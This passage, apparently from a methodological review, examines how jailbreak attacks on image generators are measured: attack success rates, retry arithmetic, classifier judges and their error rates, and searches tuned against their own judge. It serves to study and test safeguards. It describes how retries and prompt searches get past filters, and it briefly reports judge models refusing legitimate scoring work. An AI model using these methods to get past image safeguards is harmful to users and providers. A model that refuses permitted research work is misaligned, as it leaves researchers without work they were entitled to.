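Ring-A-Bell's prompts are also old, yet they transferred well. On FLUX.2, the only model on which RevGen did not come first, they reached 52.78%, against 30.50% for RevGen. So the age of an attack set is not enough to predict how well it will do.

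The choice of prompt set also changes which model looks safest. FLUX.2 had the lowest rate of the five models on five of the six sets, but the second highest on Ring-A-Bell. If the other five sets are a better guide, testing on Ring-A-Bell alone would make FLUX.2 look much less safe than it is relative to the other models.

The Ring-A-Bell figures may rest on few images. The published percentages for four of the five models fit a total of 58, but FLUX.2's 52.78% fits 19 out of 36, so its result may not come from the same prompts as the rest. The images were also very similar. *InGuard* reports the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set produces. Ring-A-Bell scored between 12 and 17 on the five models, while every other set scored above 30, so a high success rate on Ring-A-Bell is evidence about only a small range of requests.

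RevGen's compilers started from pictures that already showed the target content, so its high rates are unsurprising and do not estimate how often ordinary users' requests lead to harmful images. A better way to compare attacks is to start from the same set of original prompts and run each attack afresh on the model under test.

### The baseline without an attack

Researchers can detect many of these problems by also sending the original, unaltered prompts through the same system, with the same judge and number of attempts. The attack's contribution is the difference between the success rate with the attack and the success rate without it.

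The baseline can vary widely from one safeguard to another. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, with two images per prompt and no attack, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky image for 66.2% of prompts with an image classifier as the safeguard and 11.9% with a keyword filter. An attack with a 60% success rate would therefore do worse than no attack in the first case and about five times better than no attack in the second. Zhang and colleagues draw the baseline on their charts of attack results, so readers can make this comparison for each category.

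Liu and colleagues used 200 unaltered prompts from I2P as something close to a baseline for comparing ten attacks, including their own TCBS-Attack. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a prompt filter called Detoxify and the model's usual image filter, and used Q16, a classifier for unsafe images, to judge the results. With four images per prompt, the unaltered prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time, a higher rate than five of the ten attacks achieved. TCBS-Attack succeeded 52.5% of the time.

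The attacks started from 200 prompts in the MMA-Diffusion, UnsafeDiff and VBCDE sets, rather than from the I2P prompts. The I2P prompts may have been easier or harder, and 96.0% of them passed the prompt filter without rewriting. TCBS-Attack's 12.5-point lead over I2P therefore combines the effect of the attack with the difference between the prompts. Sending the 200 original prompts through the system unchanged would have separated the two.

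### How the rate grows with the number of images

A baseline needs the same number of attempts as the attack because every extra image is another chance to succeed. Let p be the probability that one image from a given prompt counts as a success. The probability that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all N fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the probability of at least one success is:

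1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 5%, four images give 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%, and ten give 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%. The same calculation for other values of p gives:

| Success rate per image | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 59.0% | 89.3% |

An attack that works once in 20 images can thus have an ASR of 5% or 40%, and both figures would be correct. (A judge's false alarms accumulate over N images in the same way.)

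The formula requires a new seed for each image, because reusing a seed produces the same image. It also applies to only one prompt at a time, so using the average success rate for a whole set of prompts can overstate the result considerably.

TCBS-Attack is a good example, because its two published rates differ only in N. Liu and colleagues used the same 200 prompts, generator, filters, judge and definition of success for both. The ASR-1 was 22.0%. If every prompt had that same chance on each image, the ASR-4 would be 1 − 0.78⁴, or 63.0%. The published figure is 52.5%. Other rows of the same comparison fall short as well:

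| Prompts | ASR-1 | ASR-4 if all prompts were equal | ASR-4 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCBS-Attack | 22.0% | 63.0% | 52.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 19.0% | 57.0% | 29.5% |
| I2P, unaltered | 18.5% | 55.9% | 40.0% |
| DACA | 15.5% | 49.0% | 41.0% |

The likely reason is that prompts differ in difficulty. Generating three more images adds little for a prompt that nearly always works and nothing for one that never works. Some prompts never work because the prompt filter blocks them, and a deterministic filter will block them on every retry. Blocking explains only a small part of the shortfall for TCBS-Attack, since 92.5% of its prompts passed the filter. Accounting for the blocked prompts, and assuming all the others are equally likely to succeed, lowers the predicted success rate from 63.0% to 61.3%.

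Differences among the prompts that passed could explain the rest. Suppose, for instance, that 130 of the 200 prompts each worked 34% of the time and the other 70 never worked. The expected ASR-1 would be 22.1% and the expected ASR-4 would be 52.7%, very close to the published figures. Chance could produce a gap of this size in one row, but all ten attacks and the I2P prompts fell short of the equal-prompts prediction in this comparison.

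Many other mixtures of easy and hard prompts would fit the same two rates equally well, so two rates are not enough to predict a third, and measuring ASR-10 requires generating ten images for each prompt. With 130 workable prompts and 70 hopeless ones, the ASR-10 would be about 64%. It would be about 73% if difficulty varied smoothly, following a beta distribution fitted to the same two rates, and 92% if all prompts were equally difficult.

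The ranking of attacks can also change with N. MMA had a higher success rate than DACA with one image per prompt (19.0% against 15.5%) but a lower one with four (29.5% against 41.0%). MMA's successes were concentrated on fewer prompts, which tended to work repeatedly. Which attack is better therefore depends on whether the attacker can retry. If a study records the result for every image rather than one verdict per prompt, readers can work out the success rate for any N up to the number of images generated per prompt.

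### Retrying without an attack

Repeated attempts can account for much of the success that researchers credit to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, a text model. Junjie Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks on it and other models, allowing each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but the baseline only one response. The baseline for Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%.

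Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests without a jailbreak, drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, and counted a request as a success if at least one response complied. Temperature controls how random a text model's output is, and 2.0 is a high setting. The success rate was 83%, compared with 88% for the best of the 17 jailbreaks on this model and less than 60% for most of the others.

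The two groups used different judges, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% doesn't reliably measure how much the best jailbreak added. The 83% also doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, because it comes from the same 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise for containing harmless questions. The result does show that a baseline with one attempt is far too weak a comparison for an attack with 50. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend requiring any new attack scored on the best of several attempts to beat plain retries.

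In a related experiment with 100 other requests, the average success rate per response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. The added randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. Even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

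The arithmetic also applies to images, but the figure of 83% does not. A diffusion model has no temperature setting and gets its variety from the starting noise. Retries don't help against a prompt filter that always returns the same result for the same prompt, and may help little against a model from which the concept has been largely erased. They are most likely to help when the prompt gets through and the model generates the target concept only some of the time. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the success rate of unaltered I2P prompts rose from 18.5% with one image to 40.0% with four. Comparing that 40.0% with TCBS-Attack's single-image rate of 22.0% would wrongly suggest that plain prompts were nearly twice as effective as the attack.

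### Attempts spent searching

The N in ASR-N counts only the images a study generates to score a finished attack prompt. Many attacks also query the system during the search for that prompt. TCBS-Attack tests rewordings and keeps the more promising ones, and Liu and colleagues report an average of 532 queries per attack. Its ASR-4 is therefore based on four images generated after several hundred queries, whereas the I2P prompts had four images and no search.

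Whether search queries should count as attempts depends on the attacker. Someone who can search on a private copy of the model and then send one finished prompt to a hosted service makes few visible attempts. Someone who must search on the service itself makes hundreds, and could have used them to retry the original prompt. If that prompt gets through the filters and gives a harmful image 1% of the time, 532 attempts would produce at least one success 99.5% of the time. If the filter always blocks the original prompt, retries will never succeed and the search is necessary.

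A study should therefore report the number of search queries per original prompt separately from the number of scoring images. It can then compare the attack with two baselines, one that gets N images per prompt and one that also gets a plain retry for each search query the attack used. Liu and colleagues gave all the query-based attacks the same limit of 1,000 queries, and ran a further comparison with a limit of 100.

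The images used for scoring also have to be new. A search that stops when an image succeeds will sometimes stop because of a lucky seed, just as a prompt can pass a four-in-five selection test by luck. If the study counts that image, every completed search is a success by definition. Generating N images with new seeds shows how often the finished prompt works.

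## Scoring images with unsafe-image classifiers

A test with 400 attack prompts and ten images per prompt produces 4,000 images, so many researchers use an unsafe-image classifier, a model trained to label images as safe or unsafe, to decide which are harmful. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the classifier Q16 took about 0.14 seconds per image, or under ten minutes for all 4,000. But each classifier covers only some kinds of harm, and the common ones miss about half of the generated images that people label harmful.

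### How the common classifiers decide

Most of these classifiers build on CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers. Their developers add a small component that classifies an image based on its numbers. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes and compares several of these classifiers.

Q16 compares an image's numerical representation with two learned prompts, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative images, and assigns the image to the closer one. If the two similarities are converted to probabilities that add up to 1, this is the same as using a cut-off of 0.5. Q16's developers started with ordinary sentences as prompts and adjusted their numerical form until the prompts separated 2,941 images from SMID, a database of photographs with moral ratings. They used only images that people had rated clearly good or clearly bad, so Q16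 was not trained on borderline cases. Q16 covers nine of the eleven categories in the content policy that Qu and colleagues use, including violence, hate and self-harm, but not sexual content.

The multi-headed classifier, which Jin and colleagues call Multihead Detector, has five small components on top of CLIP that separately detect sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its developers trained it on only 800 labelled images, all from text-to-image models. A study that uses it should state which of the five categories it counts.

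The Stable Diffusion safety checker compares an image with the CLIP embeddings of 20 sensitive concepts, such as nudity and sex. It blocks the image if its similarity to any concept exceeds the threshold the developers set for that concept. The checker covers only sexual content.

NudeNet includes a classifier and a detector. The classifier, trained on about 160,000 automatically labelled pictures, gives a single verdict on the whole image. The detector finds exposed body parts and gives each a label and a confidence score. Neither can recognise violence or hate. Studies that cite NudeNet do not always use the same one, so an accuracy figure for one tool may not apply to the other.

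LlavaGuard is a vision-language model fine-tuned to apply a written safety policy. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) used its default policy, which has nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters. LlavaGuard returns "safe" or "unsafe" under that policy, so the policy's wording largely determines which images count as unsafe, as a numerical cut-off does for other classifiers.

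### From a list of body parts to a success

NudeNet's detector does not decide whether an attack succeeded. Researchers have to choose which labels count and how confident the detector must be. Suppose it finds exposed buttocks in an image with a confidence of 0.62 and an exposed female breast with a confidence of 0.35. The result depends on both choices:

| Labels that count | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
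|---|---|---|---|
| Breasts, genitals, anus and buttocks | Success | Success | Failure |
| The same list without buttocks | Success | Failure | Failure |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, use the longer list to score an attack called MIND. An image of any of those body parts, exposed, counts as a success. They also raised the cut-off to 0.4 and scored some of the results again. The supplement does not state the original cut-off. Their test had 95 sexual prompts, so the published percentages convert into these counts:

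| Safeguard or model under attack | Successes, original cut-off | Successes, cut-off of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 89 | 81 |
| Qwen3Guard (text filter) | 95 | 84 |
| Image classifier | 95 | 83 |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 94 | 82 |
| SDXL (a later Stable Diffusion model) | 93 | 75 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trends are stable across models. The success rate stays above 78% everywhere, but SDXL goes from four more successes than the keyword filter to six fewer. They rescored only their own attack, MIND, so the table cannot show whether its lead over earlier attacks depends on the cut-off.

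For violent images, Yang and colleagues use Q16 with a cut-off of 0.9 instead of the usual 0.5, which had given them too many false alarms. The higher cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more violent images. Two studies that both report using Q16 may therefore have applied different tests, because their cut-offs may differ.

Averaging the outputs of two classifiers can leave one of them deciding almost every case. Suppose a study averages LlavaGuard's verdict, scored as 0 for "safe" or 1 for "unsafe", with a score between 0 and 1 from the multi-headed classifier, and counts an average above 0.5 as a success. If LlavaGuard's verdict is "safe", the average cannot exceed 0.5. If it is "unsafe", any score above zero from the other classifier brings the average above 0.5. Adding a third classifier to the average allows the other two to override LlavaGuard. For example, if LlavaGuard gives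 an image 0 and the others give it 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.53 and the image counts as a success.

Another common rule counts an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. This covers sexual content as well as the categories Q16 handles, but it also combines the two classifiers' false alarms. If each classifier flags 6% of harmless images, together they could flag as many as 12%.

### What the 2024 comparison found

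Qu and colleagues searched for unsafe keywords in LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, and on Lexica, which hosts generated ones. Three of the researchers labelled the results, with only moderate agreement. After they removed images they could not classify, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

They score each classifier by F1, which combines its misses and false alarms in one number. If TP is the number of harmful images it flags, FP the number of harmless images it flags and FN the number of harmful images it misses, then:

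F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The table gives the results for six categories. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a dash means that the classifier does not cover the category. LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V are general vision-language models of the time. The last row shows the score that a classifier would get by flagging every image, which is not from the paper but calculated from the number of safe and unsafe images in each category.

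| Classifier | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Self-harm | Harassment | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.483 | 0.475 | 0.533 |
| Multi-headed | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.426 | – | – | 0.292 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.785 | – | – | – | – | – |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.738 | – | – | – | 0.449 | – |
| NudeNet (whole image) | 0.624 | – | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.590 | 0.189 | 0.210 |
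| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.697 | 0.615 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.738 | 0.590 | 0.681 | 0.423 |
| Flagging every image | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.594 | 0.314 | 0.366 | 0.278 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers detect images of self-harm (average F1 about 0.50), harassment (about 0.43) and hate (about 0.35) much less effectively than sexual and shocking images (close to 0.8).

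The last row suggests a partly different explanation. F1 rises with the share of images that are harmful, which was 65% in the sexual category but only 16% in the hate category. A classifier that flagged every image in the sexual category, including the harmless ones, would be useless, yet it would score 0.786, matching or beating all four specialised classifiers that cover this category.

For hate, Qu and colleagues also report two classifiers' error rates, which do not depend on the share of hateful images in the test set. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates on a set that was 65% harmful, its F1 would rise from 0.42 to about 0.82, close to its score for sexual images. Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%, and its F1 would rise from 0.53 to about 0.78. For these two classifiers, much of the gap between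 categories therefore comes from the different shares of harmful images. The errors are still serious, since a judge that flags 42.5% of harmless images would give a high success rate even to an attack that produced only harmless images.

The comparison also tested whether classifiers trained on photographs work on generated images. For sexual content, the results were:

| Classifier | F1 on photographs | F1 on generated images |
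|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet (whole image) | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Multi-headed | 0.692 | 0.815 |

Of the four classifiers, only the multi-headed one, which was trained on generated images, had a higher F1 on generated images than on photographs. The other three dropped by between 0.05 and 0.11. A smaller share of the generated images were harmful (61%, against 69% of the photographs), which would lower F1 a little but cannot explain why the multi-headed classifier improved.

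Qu and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often failed on paintings and on grids of several small pictures, two formats common among generated images. To test this, they took photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly, applied an oil-painting style at increasing strengths, and arranged copies in grids. After they removed cases where the editing had changed the content, 17 photographs and 153 variations remained. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grids larger. The sample was small, and some fall was inevitable because the classifiers had judged all the original photographs correctly. The finding still matters for jailbreak tests, because an attack that asks for a painting may produce harmful images that the classifier misses.

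### Error rates on newer generated images

Jin and colleagues published a more direct test in 2025, using the 11,439 generated images that people had labelled. The last column below is a calculation from their error rates. It gives the share of images that each judge would flag if 20% of a study's images were really harmful:

| Judge | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Share flagged if 20% are harmful |
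|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 12.2% |
| Azure's image moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 19.6% |

The same images could give a success rate of 1% or nearly 20%, depending on the judge. GPT-4o's 19.6% is close to the true rate of 20% partly because its errors nearly cancel out at that rate. Of every 1,000 images, it would miss 27 harmful ones and wrongly flag 23 harmless ones.

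Q16 would flag 133 images in 1,000, and 51 of those would be harmless. It also makes attacks look more alike than they are. If one attack produced harmful images 30% of the time and another 10%, Q16 would report about 16.7% and 9.8%, so a gap of 20 points would shrink to 7. If a judge has the same error rates on both attacks' images, it multiplies the gap between the attacks' success rates by the difference between its true and false positive rates, which is about 0.35 for Q16. When very few images are harmful, Q16 overstates success. If 2% were harmful, it would flag 7%.

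Lowering the threshold can help a judge that misses too many harmful images, but only if the judge tends to score harmful images higher than harmless ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Q16 had an AUROC of 0.77 and Multihead Detector 0.87, so researchers could lower their thresholds to get fewer misses with some extra false alarms. OpenAI's service had an AUROC of 0.50, so no threshold would have made it a good judge of this set.

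Part of the problem is that the images covered more kinds of harm than most of these classifiers do. Jin and colleagues sampled the prompts for the harmful images from a collection in which 14% were sexual and 8% concerned copyright, and Q16 does not cover either. But if the images had the same mix and Q16 missed every one in those two categories, it would still have caught only about 53% of the rest. (Jin and colleagues list the Stable Diffusion safety checker among the classifiers they tested, but their results table has no row for it.)

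A classifier's error rates on one set of images may also not hold on another. Friedrich and colleagues had LlavaGuard check 1,000 images from safe prompts for each of seven models, and it flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of each model's images. Even if all of those were false alarms, the false positive rate would be well below the 4.1% that Jin and colleagues found. The harmless images in a jailbreak test often come from failed attacks and may resemble prohibited content more closely than ordinary pictures do, so the false positive rate on them could be higher than in either study.

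### Q16 in papers from 2026

Researchers still use Q16 to score attacks. *Hidden Dangers of Compositional Generation* (2026), which proposes an attack called CoRA, uses Q16 alone to decide success for violence, discrimination and self-harm. It uses GPT-4o for sexual content, which is probably sensible because Q16 does not cover it. The paper combines both sets of verdicts into one attack success rate (ASR), so the rate depends partly on how many prompts went to each judge.

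On OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, CoRA had an ASR of 39% and the older attack DACA had 38%. Q16's errors could easily produce a difference that small. On xAI's Grok-2-Image, CoRA had an ASR of 56% and DACA had 15%. Judge error is much less likely to explain that gap, unless Q16's error rates differed greatly between the two attacks' images.

MIND's results for violence are harder to reconcile with Q16's known error rates. On 100 prompts about weapons and conflict, Yang and colleagues report an ASR of 97% on both SDXL and the hosted model Wan 2.5, even with the stricter cut-off of 0.9, but Q16 flagged only 41% of harmful images in the test by Jin and colleagues. Q16 may be much better at recognising weapons than harmful images in general, or MIND, which tries many images for each prompt, may have ended up with those that Q16 was most likely to flag.

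### Attacks tuned against their own judge

If an attack's search uses scores from the same classifier that is later used to measure its success, the search favours whatever images that classifier flags, including harmless ones flagged by mistake.

MIND's search uses a nudity score, CLIP similarity and a vision-language model. Yang and colleagues name NudeNet as a suitable source for the nudity score. The search ends when an image passes the thresholds for both nudity and similarity to the original prompt. Yang and colleagues then use NudeNet to count the successes among sexual images.

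Such a search can succeed by luck, because each image it tries is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless images, and the search never produces a harmful one. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 35% in 14 images, about the average number of queries that MIND used on SDXL, and 78% in 50 images (five prompts in each of ten rounds). MIND's figure should be lower because it also requires the image to resemble the request, but a search without such a check could report many false successes even if the judge's error rate is small.

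Scoring new images from the finished prompt removes this luck, but not the classifier's consistent mistakes. If the classifier always mistakes a certain kind of flesh-coloured clothing for nudity, a search may select prompts that produce such clothing, and the classifier will mislabel new images from those prompts too.

Qu and colleagues took images that each classifier had judged correctly and changed the pixels by amounts too small to see. After random changes, the five conventional classifiers still judged at least 99.9% of the images correctly. When they used one of the strongest optimisation methods to choose the changes, accuracy fell to 0.3% or less for all five. An attack that can change only the prompt has much less control over the pixels, so it is unlikely to have such a large effect. But the experiment shows that a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images does not predict its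 accuracy on images selected to get a particular verdict.

The bias can also make a new attack look better than older attacks. If the new attack uses the judge's scores to guide its search and the older ones do not, only the new attack benefits from the judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues state that MIND and the older attacks received the same output signals and had comparable query limits, which reduces this concern, although attacks can still differ in how effectively they use those signals.

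### Rescoring with a second classifier

The usual remedy is to score the images again with a classifier that the attack did not use. This works best when nobody has selected the images to suit a classifier. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, generated 10,000 images from each version, and scored them with LlavaGuard, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and the Stable Diffusion safety checker. For the version whose training set contained no images that LlavaGuard had flagged, the four classifiers gave unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3%. But all four gave that version the lowest rate, the version trained on 1.2% unsafe images a higher rate, and the version trained on 5% a higher rate still.

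The extra classifiers were necessary because LlavaGuard had also been used to filter the training set. A model trained on the remaining images might have learned to avoid only the kinds of unsafe images that LlavaGuard detects. This is unlikely to explain the ranking, since the other three classifiers agree on it. But the rates vary twofold across the four classifiers, so none of them is a reliable estimate of how often the model produces unsafe images.

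Yang and colleagues applied the same remedy to MIND, where a nudity score had guided the search. They rescored part of their results with a detector from Falconsai that the attack had not used. These are the counts out of 95 prompts:

| Safeguard under attack | NudeNet | Falconsai |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 95 (100%) | 80 (84.21%) |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 94 (98.95%) | 80 (84.21%) |
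| Keyword filter | 89 (93.68%) | 80 (84.21%) |
| Text classifier | 76 (80.00%) | 82 (86.32%) |
| SLD (steers generation away from unsafe concepts) | 53 (55.79%) | 56 (58.95%) |
| ESD (concept erasure) | 35 (36.84%) | 37 (38.95%) |

Yang and colleagues call the trends consistent across detectors. The broad pattern is consistent, since the attack succeeds far more often against the four filters than against SLD or ESD under both detectors, but the ranking of the filters is not. The text classifier was the strongest of the four by a clear margin when images were scored with NudeNet, but the weakest, by only two prompts, when they were scored with Falconsai. The choice of detector could therefore change which filter a developer picks.

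The fall from 95 to 80 against the image classifier has at least two possible explanations. Of 100 images that NudeNet flags, all 100 might be explicit, and Falconsai might miss 16 of them. Alternatively, only 70 might be explicit, and Falconsai might catch 63 of those and repeat 21 of NudeNet's 30 mistakes. Falconsai would flag 84 images in both cases. Classifiers trained on similar pictures are likely to share some mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

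The totals can also hide disagreement about individual images. Against the text classifier, NudeNet counted 76 successes on the 95 prompts and Falconsai counted 82. The totals differ by only six, but the two detectors could have disagreed on as many as 32 prompts if none was a failure according to both. Publishing both verdicts for every image would show how often they disagreed.

A better check would also rescore the older attacks and the unaltered prompts. If Falconsai flagged about 16% fewer images than NudeNet in every case, it would probably be less sensitive or have a stricter threshold. If the count fell much further for MIND than for attacks that did not use a nudity score, tuning against the judge would be the more likely cause. Yang and colleagues rescored only MIND, so their results do not show which explanation is more likely. They also had two people check 100 random samples.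 They report high agreement between these checks and the automatic verdicts, but not the share of samples that the two people found unsafe.

Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by keeping one classifier out of the search from the start and using it as the main measure of success. It should differ from the search classifier in its training data and, if possible, in how it works. People can then review the images that the two classifiers label differently, which are usually far fewer than the full set, and a sample of those they label the same, to check for shared mistakes.

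## Scoring images with vision-language models

An unsafe-image classifier recognises only the harms its developers trained it on. A vision-language model can apply whatever policy researchers write into its instructions, so it can in principle judge forged documents and company logos as well as nudity and gore. In the test by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o caught 86.4% of harmful images, far more than any of the classifiers. But a vision-language model's verdicts depend on how researchers word the question, what they show the model alongside the image, and how they score its answers as success or failure.

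### Writing the question

A careful procedure has five steps:

1. Write the policy into the instructions, with a description of what breaks it in each category.
2. Show the image, with or without the original prompt.
3. Ask for a short reason and a label.
4. Repeat the question, or put it to several models, and combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Record any refusal to judge as a separate outcome.

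Some studies use a much simpler question. In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 "Is this image toxic or unsafe?" and told it to answer yes or no. Without a written policy, the answer depends on what GPT-4 treats as unsafe, which may be stricter or looser than the rules of the service under test. For example, a copied company logo may break a service's rules without being toxic or unsafe in the ordinary sense.

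Other judges give a score. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a paper on text models, includes a judge prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 10. Researchers who use a scale must choose which rating counts as a success, and moving that cut-off changes the attack success rate (ASR), just as it does with a classifier.

As with classifiers, two reasonable judges can apply very different standards. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which also studied text models, scored the same 12 million responses with two judges. Granite labeled 4.4% unsafe, while a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labeled 0.3% unsafe. This roughly fifteenfold difference comes entirely from the judges, so an ASR means little unless the study also publishes the judge's name and full instructions.

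Asking the judge for a reason makes its mistakes easier to find. If it flags an image for a weapon that isn't there, a reader can see that the verdict is wrong. But the reason may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, so a plausible reason is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

### Whether the judge sees the prompt

A judge that sees only the image has to decide whether the picture is harmful in itself. It can't tell whether the picture matches the request, and it may miss harm that depends on context. A picture of a politician in handcuffs, for example, could be a news photograph or a fabrication.

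Including the original prompt gives the judge context, but it can also mislead the judge. A model given a violent request may label an ambiguous picture violent, or score the request rather than the image. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images are harmful. Without the prompt, a judge flags 160 of them and 24 harmless images, for a measured success rate of 18.4%. With the prompt, it flags 180 harmful images and 80 harmless ones, for a rate of 26.0%. The judge catches 20 more harmful images with the prompt, but the other 56 of the 76 additional successes are false.

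Researchers can measure which of these effects is larger by scoring a human-labelled sample both ways. They can also ask the model first whether the image breaks the policy, without showing it the prompt, and then whether the image matches the original prompt. Recording both answers prevents a harmful image of the wrong subject from being counted as a full success.

There is less reason to show the judge the attack prompt, because its wording is often designed to make a harmful request look innocent. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), whose evidence comes only from text models, put wrappers around harmful responses without changing their content. The wrappers fooled every general-purpose language model tested as a judge, but a dedicated classifier resisted them. A small human audit confirmed that the wrapped responses were still harmful. An image judge that reads the attack prompt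 might be influenced in a similar way, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Telling the judge what to look for

Zhang and colleagues give the judge a description of the harm instead of the prompt. For each prompt in T2I-RiskyPrompt, annotators noted what makes the resulting images risky. The detector includes this note in its question to the judge, which checks whether a new image contains the elements listed. If it does, the image counts as risky.

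With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, the detector recognised 91.8% of risky images. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Q16, LAION's NSFW detector and several vision-language models that received only a definition of each category. These are some of the results, with the average over all 14 categories:

| Category | Q16 | LAION's detector | Qwen 3B, definition | Qwen 3B, annotators' reasons |
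|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 10.5% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Bloody content | 88.5% | 2.2% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Terrifying content | 94.8% | 1.9% | 97.7% | 92.2% |
| Illegal trade | 21.4% | 22.7% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Logos | 0.2% | 0.3% | 63.6% | 95.2% |
| Cartoon characters | 10.3% | 0.5% | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 17.1% | 71.0% | 91.8% |

The two classifiers have low averages largely because they were not built to detect most of the categories. Within their own fields, LAION's detector beats the 91.8% method on explicit pornography, and Q16 beats it on terrifying content.

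The two Qwen columns are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the instructions. The annotators' reasons raised the score in nine categories and lowered it in five, by at most 5.5 points. More than half of the average gain came from two categories, illegal trade and "other illegal content", where the score rose from 8.2% to 89.9%. The definition of illegal trade covers the unauthorised transport or sale of firearms and other restricted goods. A picture rarely shows whether a sale is authorised, so this definition is much harder to apply than a list of objects to look for.

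The 91.8% is a true positive rate, because it was measured only on risky images. A detector that always answered "yes" would score 100%. In a study where 20% of the images were harmful, this detector would flag 22.4% of all images if it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, and 42.4% if it wrongly flagged 30% of them. A question that names a particular object might make a "yes" more likely, so anyone who adopts the method should also test it on harmless images, including those from failed attacks.

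The notes also describe images that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX generated from unaltered prompts. If an attack produces the same kind of harm with different visual elements, a judge that checks only for the elements listed in the notes could label a harmful image safe. People also have to spend time writing new notes for each new prompt set.

### Refusals and votes

Vision-language models have their own safeguards and sometimes refuse to judge. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for text models, reports that Llama-3-8B often refused to act as a judge even with custom instructions. GPT-4o refused to reword pornographic prompts for Zhang and colleagues. Researchers should therefore expect some refusals when they submit explicit images.

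Wang and colleagues counted a refusal as a verdict of "harmful". This is a reasonable guess, but a model may also refuse a harmless image, perhaps because it shows a real person. Suppose a judge answers "yes" for 300 of 1,000 images, "no" for 640, and refuses the other 60. The ASR is 36.0% if refusals count as harmful, 30.0% if they count as harmless, and 31.9% if the study leaves them out. Having people label the 60 images would take little work and would show how many are harmful.

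Voting can reduce mistakes, but the result depends on the rule. If five judges each had the error rates that Jin and colleagues found for GPT-4o, and their mistakes were independent, the possible rules would perform as follows:

| Votes needed to count as harmful | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, no vote | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Any one of five | Over 99.9% | 13.7% |
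| Three of five | 98.0% | 0.02% |
| Four of five | 86.0% | Under 0.01% |
| All five | 48.1% | Under 0.01% |

A real judge's mistakes are correlated. A model that consistently misreads an image will give the wrong answer all five times, so repeating the question removes only the random part of the error. OpenAI's consensus of ten judgements for Images 2.0 has the same limit if all ten came from the same grader.

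Using different models should help more. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tests text models, used five judges from five companies and required at least four to agree that a response was harmful. An earlier version of the study had three judges, but one confirmed 99% to 100% of responses, so its vote carried almost no information and the panel's rule amounted to a single vote. The researchers kept every judge's verdict so others can apply a different rule without running the judges again.

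A judge that flags fewer outputs overall may still flag some that another judge passes. In *Escaping Alignment*, the HarmBench classifier flagged far fewer responses than Granite. But two of the 400 text prompts never produced a success according to the HarmBench classifier, and 23 never did when both judges had to agree, so the classifier must have flagged some responses that Granite passed.

### How closely model judges match people

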